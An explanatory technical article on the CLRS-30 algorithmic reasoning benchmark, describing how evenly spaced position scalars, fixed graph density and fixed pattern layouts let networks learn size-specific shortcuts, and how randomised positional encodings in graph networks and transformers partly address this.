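# Overfitting to fixed training distributions in algorithmic reasoning benchmarks: positions, graph density and reused data

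## What does a benchmark for learned algorithms measure?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to carry out known algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph. Insertion sort already sorts any list without error, so nobody expects the networks to replace textbook methods. Researchers study the networks partly because training on classical algorithms might help them with problems that don't have a textbook form, and partly because a known algorithm provides an exact standard for judging a network.

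Running an algorithm yields the right answer for an input of any size, so a researcher can train a network on lists of sixteen numbers and test it on lists of sixty-four without anyone labelling the data. The researcher also controls the size, structure and number of the generated problems, and can construct corner cases on which a wrong rule would fail. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, gave this control as a main reason for building a benchmark out of algorithms. They argued that larger or more awkward test problems can show how far a model has learned the algorithm "as opposed to overfitting to specific statistics of the training data".

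Before CLRS-30, research groups tended to generate their own data, which made results hard to compare. The benchmark is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković's team at DeepMind started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and kept thirty. They dropped NP-hard problems, for which nobody can reliably compute correct answers at large sizes. They dropped tasks with numerical answers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. They also dropped algorithms that need extra memory during the run, such as merge sort. The remaining thirty cover sorting, searching, divide and conquer, greedy methods, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry.

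### Insertion sort as the benchmark records it

CLRS-30 turns every problem into a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. The list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] becomes five nodes, one for each element. Each node carries its value and a position scalar, a number between 0 and 1 that gives its place in the original order. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula as (i − 1)/n for node i of n, so the five nodes carry 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The scalars also break ties, and their even spacing causes errors at new problem sizes.

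Insertion sort takes the elements from left to right and inserts each one into its place among those already sorted. Moving values between nodes would require the network to predict numbers, so the values stay where they are and pointers store the order. Each node points to its predecessor in the current list, and the head points to itself. The whole run looks like this, with each node named by its value.

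| Step | Current order | Node inserted | Predecessor pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | none | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 2→2, 4→2, 5→4, 3→5, 1→3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | 2→2, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4, 1→5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1→1, 2→1, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4 |

The last row of pointers is the output. The intermediate pointers are hints, the benchmark's term for intermediate states used as training targets. Two other hints mark the node being inserted and the slot where it belongs. The inputs, hints and output of one run form its full record, called a trajectory.

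Textbook pseudocode for insertion sort moves an element back one place at a time. A graph network can compare the element with all the sorted ones at once, so CLRS-30 records each insertion as a single step. The benchmark compresses its other algorithms similarly, with the aim of making each hint predictable from the previous one after a single round of messages between nodes.

Hints matter because it is hard to tell from an output which method produced it. Every correct sorting algorithm returns the same final pointers for the same list, so only the intermediate states distinguish insertion sort from quicksort. It is less clear whether hints make networks better at the task. Mahdavi and colleagues compared the original baselines with and without hints on the larger test problems. The message-passing network did better without them on 22 of the 30 algorithms, and its average rose from 51.02%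 to 60.04%.

### The encode-process-decode loop

The baseline networks share a design called encode-process-decode. An encoder, here a set of simple linear layers, turns the inputs and current hints into vectors: one vector hᵢ for each node i, one vector eⱼᵢ for each pair of nodes, and one vector g for the graph as a whole. A processor then performs one step of computation. In the message-passing neural network, the baseline that matters most in what follows, the step is

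mᵢ = maxⱼ f(hⱼ, hᵢ, eⱼᵢ, g)

h′ᵢ = r(hᵢ, mᵢ)

The learned function f computes a message from node j to node i. In this baseline, node i receives a message from every node, regardless of which edges the problem contains. It keeps the largest value in each coordinate over all these messages. A second learned function r combines the result with the node's old vector to give the new one. A decoder then predicts the next hints from the new vectors, and at the end of the run it predicts the output. To predict a pointer, it scores every possible target node and picks the one with the highest score.

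The loop then starts again with the same weights. The two equations don't fix the number of nodes or steps, so a processor trained on sixteen nodes will run on sixty-four. If f and r encode the true rule for one step of insertion sort, the result of the longer run should also be correct.

Training penalises errors in both the hints and the output. To stabilise training, the baseline receives the true hints half the time and its own predictions otherwise, a method called noisy teacher forcing. At test time it has only its own predictions, so an early mistake can affect every later step. The benchmark still supplies the number of steps, so the network does not have to decide when to stop.

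### The fixed settings and the first results

For each algorithm, Veličković and colleagues published one canonical dataset with these settings:

| Split | Trajectories | Nodes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 16 |
| Validation | 32 | 16 |
| Test | 32 | 64 |

Tasks with a single answer for the whole graph are an exception, with more validation and test trajectories to make up for having fewer predictions in each. String matching is another. It uses 20 nodes in training and 80 in testing, and every training problem has a pattern of four characters, according to Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*.

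Numerical inputs come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Most graph problems use Erdős–Rényi graphs, written ER(n, p), in which the generator joins each pair of n nodes independently with probability p. Each algorithm has one value of p. Ibarz and colleagues report 0.5 for most algorithms and 0.2 for articulation points, bridges and Kruskal's spanning-tree algorithm, where denser graphs would produce very long trajectories.

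The validation problems are in-distribution: they are new but come from the same generator settings as the training problems. The test problems are out-of-distribution because they are four times as large. On the validation set, the message-passing network had an average micro-F1 score of 96.63% over the thirty algorithms and scored above 90% on 27 of them. On the test set, it averaged 44.99% over the eight families of algorithms, or 51.02% if each of the thirty algorithms counts equally. For pointer outputs, micro-F1 equals the share of pointers predicted correctly.

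| Algorithm | Validation, 16 nodes | Test, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.00% | 99.89% |
| Bellman–Ford shortest paths | 99.48% | 92.01% |
| Bridges | 100.00% | 72.69% |
| Topological sort | 100.00% | 52.60% |
| Strongly connected components | 100.00% | 24.37% |
| Insertion sort | 96.74% | 19.81% |
| Depth-first search | 100.00% | 6.54% |

Veličković and colleagues already suspected the cause when they presented the validation scores. They wrote that a network that passes messages between all pairs of nodes has many degrees of freedom and may fit details of the input, such as graph size, instead of the underlying rule. The baselines' rankings give this some support. Of the five baselines, the message-passing network had the best validation score on insertion sort and the worst test score. The pointer graph network, which sends messages only along links found in the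 inputs and hints, averaged only 89.47% in validation but came first on the test set.

The drop alone does not prove the suspicion, though. When the size increases from 16 to 64, position scalars move closer together and, because p stays fixed, each node gains neighbours. The trajectories of many algorithms also grow longer, which gives small errors more steps to accumulate. A network that had learned nearly the right rule for one step could still score badly after a long run. The baselines tended to do best on algorithms with few steps, such as breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, so accumulated error probably accounts for part of the loss. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one at a time.

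Scores have risen substantially since 2022. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, raised the average score of their baseline models from 83.63% to 88.41% by training the encoder to preserve more information about the current state. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, reached a mean of 96.64% on larger problems with a network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it using each possible intermediate node. Neural networks are therefore not bound to fail at four times the training size. But a high test score, like the high validation scores in 2022, leaves open which rule produced it.

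### Why a perfect fit can leave the algorithm open

Breadth-first and depth-first search both explore a graph from a starting node, and in CLRS-30 both return, for each node, a pointer to the node from which the search reached it. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before turning back. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the two return identical pointers on trees, which are connected graphs without loops. In a tree, only one path leads from the starting node to any other node, so both searches must follow it.

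Adding a single edge can make breadth-first and depth-first search give different outputs. In a graph whose only edges run from A to B and from A to C, both algorithms, starting at A, point B and C back to A. If an edge also joins B to C, breadth-first search still reaches C from A, but depth-first search goes from A to B and then to C, so C now points to B.

Suppose a network has trained on the outputs for a million trees and gets every one right. It may have learned either search, or a third rule that agrees with both on trees. More trees would not help determine which, even in a separate validation set. The hints could, because the two searches visit nodes in different orders, and this is one argument for recording them.

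CLRS-30 trains on ER(16, 0.5) graphs rather than trees. These graphs have 60 edges on average, against 15 for a tree on sixteen nodes, and the two searches usually disagree on them. More generally, training data can only rule out rules that fail somewhere on the training distribution. If every training problem has sixteen nodes, the data cannot rule out a rule that works only at that size, and the same is true of a rule that depends on the graphs' usual density.

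Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder testing conditions. For a learned algorithm, a shortcut is any rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without being the intended procedure. Training can let shortcuts through when the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this term for a machine-learning pipeline that can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The predictor it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

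D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which using the wrong feature improves performance on the training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information about the label, so the best predictor on that data had to use it. Algorithm benchmarks don't have this conflict, because the algorithm itself generates the labels without noise, and a network that executed it correctly would get full marks in training, validation and testing. The problem is that other rules can also get full marks in training and validation.

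Mahdavi and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on CLRS-30 tasks. On articulation points, the task of finding nodes whose removal disconnects a graph, all their architectures scored 100% in-distribution but between 69% and 88% out-of-distribution. That spread could reflect differences in design as much as chance. The results on matrix chain order, the task of finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest operations, fit the definition more closely. Models of one kind all reached 99.5% in-distribution, so the validation score gave no way to choose among them. On larger problems, some scored around 60% and others around 80%, with large variation even between models that started from the same initial weights.

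### What it means to have learned the procedure

A network has learned the procedure if it gives the correct output on any valid input, of any size or density, not only on inputs like those in its training set. A finite test can refute this but not prove it, and the most useful tests vary whatever the training data held constant. This definition concerns only the network's outputs, so a network trained on insertion sort would pass even if it sorted by some faster parallel method, as long as it never failed.

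Faithful execution is a stricter standard, under which the intermediate steps must also match those of the algorithm. It matters to anyone who wants to inspect the computation, or who trained on hints hoping the network would learn the rule for a single step. To test the official CLRS baseline against this standard, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained it on insertion sort and applied its output decoder to the node vectors after every step, on 64 lists of sixteen elements. After four steps, half of the lists already decoded as fully sorted, although the reference algorithm never finished before step 14. The network's hint predictions stayed poor throughout the run. This result is hard to reconcile with insertion sort, although, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge, it does not establish which method the network used.

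Yu and colleagues caution that matching an algorithm's intermediate states, or hints, does not by itself show that a network executes the algorithm faithfully. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks that reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but still made errors on deeper graphs.

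## How do node positions let a model fit one problem size?

Every algorithm in CLRS-30 takes position scalars as part of its input. Finding bridges or a convex hull only requires distinct node labels, but depth-first search also requires the nodes' order. In CLRS-30, it starts from the node with the lowest index and always moves to the unexplored neighbour with the lowest index. A network that imitates it has to compare the indices of any two nodes using only the scalars (i − 1)/n, which preserve the order but whose values also depend on n.

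| | 16 nodes | 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| First four positions | 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875 | 0, 0.0156, 0.0313, 0.0469 |
| Gap between consecutive nodes | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Last position | 0.9375 | 0.9844 |

If every training problem has sixteen nodes, a network can find the next node in the order by adding 1/16 to the current position. This rule never fails in training or on the validation set. On 64 nodes, it skips three nodes at a time. Node 1 is at position 0, and adding 1/16 gives 0.0625, which is the position of node 5. Mahdavi and colleagues identify this constant difference as a spurious correlation that models may rely on. A looser rule that treats two nodes as consecutive whenever their positions differ by less than 0.1 also fails. It selects one node on each side at n = 16, but six on each side at n = 64.

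A network could also go wrong without any such rule. The sixteen training positions form only 120 pairs, and a network that orders them all correctly gets a perfect score. A 64-node problem has 2,016 pairs. In 1,896 of them, at least one value never occurred in training, and the smallest gap between values is a quarter of what it was. Training on sixteen evenly spaced nodes would not correct a network that cannot distinguish values less than 1/16 apart.

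### The quarter-graph test

Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the positions, without adding the extra neighbours and longer runs of a full 64-node problem. They started with a network that had reached perfect accuracy on depth-first search with sixteen nodes. They then took a 64-node graph, kept only its first sixteen nodes and the edges among them, and gave the network this smaller graph.

An Erdős–Rényi generator decides on each edge independently, so a sixteen-node piece of an ER(64, p) graph has the same distribution as an ER(16, p) graph. The nodes also keep the same order, which is all that depth-first search uses from their indices. Only the position values differ, running from 0 to 15/64 (about 0.23) instead of from 0 to 0.94. With these values, the network no longer executed the search correctly.

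A procedure that used only the order of the nodes would have given the same answers as before, so this network must have depended on the positions' numerical values. Mahdavi and colleagues describe the failure without giving a score, so its size is unknown. The test also changes both the spacing and the range of the positions at once. In a full 64-node problem, the spacing shrinks just as much but the positions still reach almost to 1, so the test doesn't measure how much of the loss on larger problems comes from positions.

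### Sorted random positions

Two groups proposed the same remedy in 2022. For each training problem, they draw n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, sort them from smallest to largest, and assign them to the nodes in order. Five nodes might receive 0.08, 0.31, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.90 in one problem, and 0.22, 0.27, 0.41, 0.44 and 0.95 in the next. The positions still increase from node to node but are no longer evenly spaced, so a network that adds 1/16 to find the next node now makes errors in training.

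Ibarz and colleagues replaced the positions in all training problems with random ones. Mahdavi and colleagues found that training converged more slowly with random positions, because the network needs many steps to learn how arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1 are ordered. They therefore gave each training graph a 50% chance of random positions and kept even spacing for the rest, as well as for validation and testing. The mixture makes training easier, but in principle a network could detect the evenly spaced problems and keep using the shortcut on those.

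When a network trains on sixteen nodes with random positions, it regularly has to order nodes that lie as close together as those in the 64-node test set. The smallest of n random numbers exceeds x only if all n of them do, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. By symmetry, the gap between any two consecutive numbers has the same distribution. For n = 16 and x = 1/64, the probability is (63/64)¹⁶, or about 0.78, so about 22% of the gaps are smaller than 1/64. That is about three of the fifteen gaps in each problem.

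Training on random positions can still miss whole arrangements of nodes. The chance that all sixteen nodes fall between 0 and 0.25, as in the quarter-graph test, is 4⁻¹⁶, or one in 4.3 billion. Mahdavi and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 graphs, so each network's training included at most 640,000 problems and almost certainly none like this. Random positions should help a network that compares nodes two at a time, because training covers the comparisons it will need. They help less if the network's rule depends on how many nodes fall within a given part of the scale, since no training problem puts 64 nodes between 0 and 1.

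### How much random positions helped

Mahdavi and colleagues compared three ways of encoding positions on seven tasks. They trained without hints, on 100,000 problems per task instead of the usual 1,000, and tested on problems four times as large. If a problem had its own graph, their message-passing network sent messages only along that graph's edges. The third encoding comes from transformers and represents each position by sines and cosines.

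| Task | Even positions | Random positions | Transformer encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 25.36% | 31.71% | 11.90% |
| Maximum subarray (Kadane) | 26.60% | 47.85% | 12.97% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.82% | 99.79% | 31.45% |
| String matching | 8.24% | 7.67% | 1.32% |
| Matrix chain order | 80.69% | 92.07% | 30.96% |
| Topological sort | 82.62% | 84.17% | 33.28% |
| Breadth-first search | 100.00% | 100.00% | 49.40% |
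| Mean | 60.47% | 66.18% | 24.47% |

Maximum subarray and matrix chain order account for more than four fifths of the total gain from random positions. Kadane's algorithm solves maximum subarray by finding the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, and matrix chain order decides how to group adjacent matrices in a product. Both depend on which element comes next, which plausibly explains why a rule tied to a gap of 1/16 would hurt performance most on these tasks. Two of the other tasks had almost no room to improve. Over all 24 tasks that remain distinct without hints, the mean rose only from 69.23% to 71.11%.

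Random positions raised the score on depth-first search by only about six points, even though the quarter-graph test had shown the dependence on position values on that task. Either the network still handled positions badly, or most of its errors on large graphs have other causes.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried an encoding that helps to decide between these. It replaces the scalars with a feature on each ordered pair of nodes (i, j), equal to 1 if i < j and 0 otherwise. This feature has no spacing or range that could change. Any sixteen nodes from a larger graph look exactly like a sixteen-node training problem, so the quarter-graph test would not alter the input. The network must pass messages between all pairs of nodes to use the feature.

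Such a fully connected network scored 15.07% on depth-first search with even positions, 25.29% with random positions and 28.19% with the pairwise feature. The numerical values can explain only part of the failure, since the score stayed below 30% without them. The pairwise feature still depends partly on size, because the last node now comes after 63 others instead of 15, but its low score rules out the gap of 1/16 as the main cause. Averaged over the seven tasks, random positions scored 63.24%, the pairwise feature 61.23% and even positions 54.85%.

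### The fixed boundary in string matching

String matching is the task of finding where a short pattern occurs in a longer text. CLRS-30 puts both into one row of nodes, with the text first and the pattern after it. With twenty nodes and a four-character pattern in every training problem, the pattern always occupies positions 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Ibarz and colleagues warn that a model could base all its computations on this fixed layout.

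In the eighty-node test problems, the pattern has sixteen characters. Dividing by n keeps proportions constant as problems grow but shrinks each step. The pattern therefore still begins at 0.80, since 64/80 equals 16/20, but its characters are now only 0.0125 apart. A network that had learned only that the pattern begins at 0.80 would still find its start, while one that had learned to look for it at the four training positions would read every fourth character and miss the other twelve.

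Random positions alone do not remove this shortcut. The pattern's first character no longer has a fixed position value, but it is still the seventeenth node in every training problem, so a network that can order the nodes can find it by rank. This may be why string matching gained nothing in the comparison by Mahdavi and colleagues, who did not vary the pattern's length. Ibarz and colleagues varied both the length and the positions, and reached 78.67% on the naive string matcher, where none of the original baselines had exceeded 3.92%. They also changed the architecture and other parts of the training, so the positions' contribution can't be determined from this score. The same model reached only 19.51% on the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which solves the same problem with a more complicated procedure.

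### Hints that never change

Some of the hints in CLRS-30 also give the order of the nodes. Ibarz and colleagues counted eleven algorithms with a pointer hint that gives a fixed ordering of the nodes, including binary search, matrix chain order, task scheduling and both string matchers. This hint is the same in every training problem and at every step of the run.

The network receives this hint as input and only has to copy it, but at a single problem size it can also predict the hint correctly by memorising which position points to which. For example, it can learn that the node at 0.3125 points to the node at 0.25. Training and validation scores are the same either way. On 64 nodes, the memorised pointers are wrong, and the wrong order affects the rest of the run because the network takes its own predictions as input for the next step.

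Ibarz and colleagues turned the hint into an ordinary input for these eleven algorithms. The network receives the correct ordering at every step, for any problem size, instead of having to predict it. This loses no information because the algorithms don't compute the ordering.

### Randomised positions in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a closely related problem. A transformer updates the vector for each token, or unit of input, by taking a weighted average over the other tokens. Nothing in this operation, called attention, depends on the order of the tokens, so designers add it through positional encodings. The original transformer adds the following values to the vector of the token at position pos, where d is the length of the vector:

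PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is a count rather than a fraction, so consecutive tokens are one apart at every length, but longer inputs contain position numbers that never occurred in training. Training on 16-node problems leaves out three quarters of the positions in a 64-node problem, which probably explains why this encoding did so badly in the CLRS comparison. Learned encodings, which store a separate trained vector for every position, have an even more serious problem. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes them as inherently undefined beyond the training length.

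Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, applied random positions to this case. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a maximum position L well above the length M of the longest test sequence.
2. At each training step, draw a sequence length n between 1 and the longest training length N.
3. Draw n different whole numbers between 1 and L and sort them.
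4. Give the j-th token the encoding of the j-th smallest number.

A sequence of three tokens might receive the encodings for positions 212, 840 and 1,977. The procedure is the same at test time, with M numbers instead of n. It works with any encoding, including relative ones, which use the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

Ruoss and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens, tested on lengths from 41 to 500, and set L to 2,048. Their fifteen tasks included reversing a string and adding binary numbers. Randomisation raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average. The table compares randomised relative encodings with the best of six non-randomised encoding choices.

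| Task | Guessing | Best without randomisation | Randomised relative encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing duplicate | 50% | 56.5% | 100.0% |
| Reverse string | 50% | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate string | 50% | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Bucket sort | 20% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Solve equation | 20% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Parity | 50% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Binary multiplication | 50% | 52.2% | 50.1% |

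These scores are the best of thirty runs for each task and encoding, using ten random seeds and three learning rates, because Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer could solve each task at all. The typical run did worse. On reverse string, for example, the average over the ten seeds was 77.1%. Several tasks stayed close to guessing under every encoding, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the only obstacle. Ruoss and colleagues also point to attention becoming less focused as sequences grow.

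Leaving the random numbers unsorted lowered scores by 15.7 points on average. The transformer evidently used the order of the positions but did not need their exact values.

By the same calculation as before, forty tokens spread over 2,048 positions lie about 50 apart on average, and 500 tokens lie about 4 apart. Only about 8% of the gaps in a forty-token training sequence are 4 or smaller. As in CLRS-30, training includes the individual distances that occur in the test, but not sequences in which all tokens are that close together.

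### What later work added and corrected

Ruoss and colleagues said the main limitation of their method was that the maximum test length must be known in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed this limitation by drawing real numbers instead of whole ones. They sorted random values between 0 and 1 during training and spaced the positions evenly over the same range at test time. This is nearly the scheme that Mahdavi and colleagues had used for graphs, and it leaves room for any number of tokens. On a copying task with sine and cosine encodings, it kept about 80% accuracy at twice the training length, though accuracy fell as inputs grew longer.

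A control experiment by Shimizu and colleagues shows how closely the test positions have to resemble the training draws. With uniform random positions in training and evenly spaced positions at test time, the model scored 83.7% on unseen lengths. When they drew the training positions from a bell curve centred on the middle of the range but kept the even spacing at test time, the score dropped to 0.0%. It recovered to 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve. Randomizing the training positions was therefore not enough. Evenly spaced test positions work after uniform training because they look like an unusually regular draw from the uniform distribution.

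Randomising positions does not always preserve performance at familiar lengths. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned language models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and tested them on up to 128,000. On questions that require combining three facts from a long text, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 95.1% at the training lengths after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 82.9% with randomised positions. Randomised positions also gave a slightly lower average at the longer lengths, 79.7% against 83.6%. They gave a better result only at 128,000 tokens, 72.8% against 63.0%.

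Mehta and colleagues raised the average at unseen lengths substantially, to 90.3%, by combining randomisation with YaRN, a method that rescales a model's positional encoding for longer texts. They also widened the range of random positions gradually during training. On a second benchmark, using the full range from the start lowered the average at longer lengths from 72.7% to 66.5%. Like the half-and-half mixture for graphs, the gradual schedule makes a difficult training task easier.

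Randomizing positions also doesn't address which tokens appear at each position. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes the obstacle as a shift in the joint distribution of tokens and positions. Even if the model saw every position number in training, particular tokens may now appear at positions where they never appeared before. One remedy, position coupling, gives related tokens the same position number, for example digits in the same column of an addition problem. It works well in arithmetic, but someone has to know in advance which tokens are related.

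#### Which steps stay the same at every length

Some of the remaining difficulty lies in the tasks. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) analysed one attention head that uses only positions to pick out a target for each token. If its score depends on the distance between tokens and peaks at a distance of one, the head finds the previous token at any length. But when the task is to copy the first half of a sequence of length n into the second half, the target lies n/2 tokens back, and this distance grows with n. They proved that a head with a single fixed peak cannot follow the target as n changes.

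The position scalars in CLRS-30 express each node's position as a fraction of n. A jump back by half the sequence is therefore always 0.5, but the step to the previous node shrinks from 1/16 to 1/64 as n grows from 16 to 64. Integer positions keep that step at 1, but the half-sequence jump then grows with n. An algorithm may need both distances to stay constant.

Han and colleagues also considered a head that receives the position as a single number and scores each candidate linearly. A straight line has its maximum at one end, so this head can select the first or last token available to it but not one in between. This result does not apply to graph networks for CLRS-30, because their message functions are not linear. The theory also does not cover tasks that depend on the tokens' content, such as sorting.

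Experiments also show that no positional encoding suits every task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers with nine positional encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. Different tasks needed different encodings, and none of the seven theories they examined accounts for this. At least one encoding let the transformers generalize to the larger inputs when deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, but none did for binary addition or parity. The parity result is weak evidence about positions because the transformers could not fit the training data for that task.

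Leaving out positional encodings has also had some success. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that favoured this for longer inputs, and notes that the widely used rotary encoding, which rotates vectors by an angle proportional to position, generalises poorly across lengths. However, Ruoss and colleagues' transformers without encodings scored close to chance on most tasks. The difference probably comes from the architecture. In most language models each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model can infer a token's position from the tokens before it. Shimizu and colleagues point out that the argument for omitting encodings applies only to such models. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers had no such restriction, and neither do the graph networks for CLRS-30, which without positions would receive an unordered set of nodes.

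Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, tried randomised positions on a text version of the CLRS-30 tasks. They trained a plain transformer and one connected to a pre-trained graph network on problems of sizes 4 to 8 and 12. Randomised positions helped the combined model mostly at size 10, between the training sizes, and less at size 14. Even at size 10, that model did not beat the plain transformer on binary search, minimum, maximum subarray and quickselect. All four tasks require finding a particular index in a list, and Bounsi and colleagues suspect that the model could not handle lists that end at an index where no training list had ended.

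## How does a fixed graph density let a model fit one neighbourhood size?

Each node in an ER(n, p) graph has n − 1 possible neighbours, so its average number of neighbours, or average degree, is (n − 1)p. CLRS-30 keeps p fixed while the graphs grow from 16 nodes to 64, so the average degree rises by a factor of 4.2. The table gives the arithmetic for the two values of p in the benchmark.

| | ER(16, 0.5) | ER(64, 0.5) | ER(16, 0.2) | ER(64, 0.2) |
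|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 7.5 | 31.5 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Standard deviation of the degree | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Largest possible degree | 15 | 63 | 15 | 63 |
| Chance that two nodes are more than two steps apart | 1 in 112 | 1 in 110 million | 45% | 6% |

At p = 0.5, every possible graph on sixteen labelled nodes is equally likely, but degrees and edge counts still concentrate around their averages, as Mahdavi and colleagues point out. About 96% of training nodes have between 4 and 11 neighbours, while about 95% of test nodes have between 24 and 39.

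A node in a sixteen-node training graph can have at most 15 neighbours, whatever the value of p. In ER(64, 0.5), a node has 15 or fewer with a probability of about 1 in 53,000, and the 32 test graphs contain 2,048 nodes in total, so probably no test node has a degree that could occur in a training graph. Drawing p at random during training stops the degree from being nearly constant, but even with p = 1 the training degrees are lower than the test degrees.

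For the tasks with p = 0.2, however, a sixteen-node graph with p = 0.84 has the same average degree as the test graphs. But such a graph almost never contains a bridge, so it would be of little use for teaching a network to find bridges.

At p = 0.5, a node is linked to about half of the other nodes at either graph size, so a rule based on the proportion of nodes that are neighbours could transfer to larger graphs where a rule based on the number of neighbours would not.

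### Larger graphs can be easier to search

A fixed p also changes the distances between nodes. Two nodes are more than two steps apart if no edge joins them and they have no neighbour in common. Any third node is a neighbour of both with probability p², so the chance of this is

(1 − p)(1 − p²)^(n − 2)

In an ER(16, 0.5) graph, the probability that two given nodes are more than two steps apart is 0.5 × 0.75¹⁴, or about 0.0089. The graph has 120 pairs of nodes, so on average 1.07 pairs are this far apart. These pairs tend to cluster around nodes with few neighbours, so some graphs have several and others none, but more than a quarter of the graphs have at least one. With 64 nodes, the expected number over all 2,016 pairs is only 0.00002. An ER(64, 0.5) graph therefore almost always has a diameter of 2, meaning that any node can reach any other in at most two steps, while ER(16, 0.5) graphs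 often have a diameter of 3.

Breadth-first search starts from one node, and the average number of nodes more than two steps from it is 0.13 in the training graphs and less than 0.000001 in the test graphs. The larger test graphs therefore require no more steps than the training graphs, and occasionally fewer. The baseline's 99.89% score on breadth-first search is good evidence that it copes with more neighbours, but doesn't show whether it can carry out a longer search.

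Other algorithms do run for longer on larger graphs. Depth-first search visits nodes one at a time, and Prim's algorithm adds one node per step as it builds a minimum spanning tree (the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes). For these algorithms, going from 16 to 64 nodes both lengthens the run and enlarges every neighbourhood.

### Sums, means and maxima

A graph network combines the messages that reach a node into a single vector, and the operation it uses determines how the node's degree affects the result. Suppose a network is learning breadth-first search, and each neighbour sends 1 if the search has reached it. Unreached neighbours should send 0, but because training was imperfect, they send 0.04. The receiving node must compute whether the search has reached at least one neighbour.

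| | 8 neighbours | 15 neighbours | 32 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, none reached | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Sum, one reached | 1.28 | 1.56 | 2.24 |
| Mean, none reached | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean, one reached | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Maximum, none reached | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Maximum, one reached | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network would be right on every sixteen-node training graph whether it compared the sum of the messages with 0.8, compared their mean with 0.08, or used their maximum. With 32 neighbours, small errors in the messages are enough to push the sum above 0.8, so the network marks nodes as reached too early. The mean falls below 0.08 because the other 31 neighbours dilute the single real signal, so the network fails to mark a node as reached when it should. The maximum gives the right answer at any degree.

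The maximum depends somewhat on degree. If the messages carry values spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as edge weights, the largest of d values averages d/(d + 1), which is 0.89 for 8 neighbours and 0.97 for 32. The average smallest value falls from 0.11 to 0.03. The next part of the network then receives values from a narrower range than it trained on.

Veličković and colleagues used the maximum in their message-passing baseline and found that the sum did worse on every task. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Outside the range of the training data, such networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in experiments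 with other depths and widths. A sum over four times as many neighbours takes the network's input outside the training range, where the output continues in a straight line even if the correct function curves.

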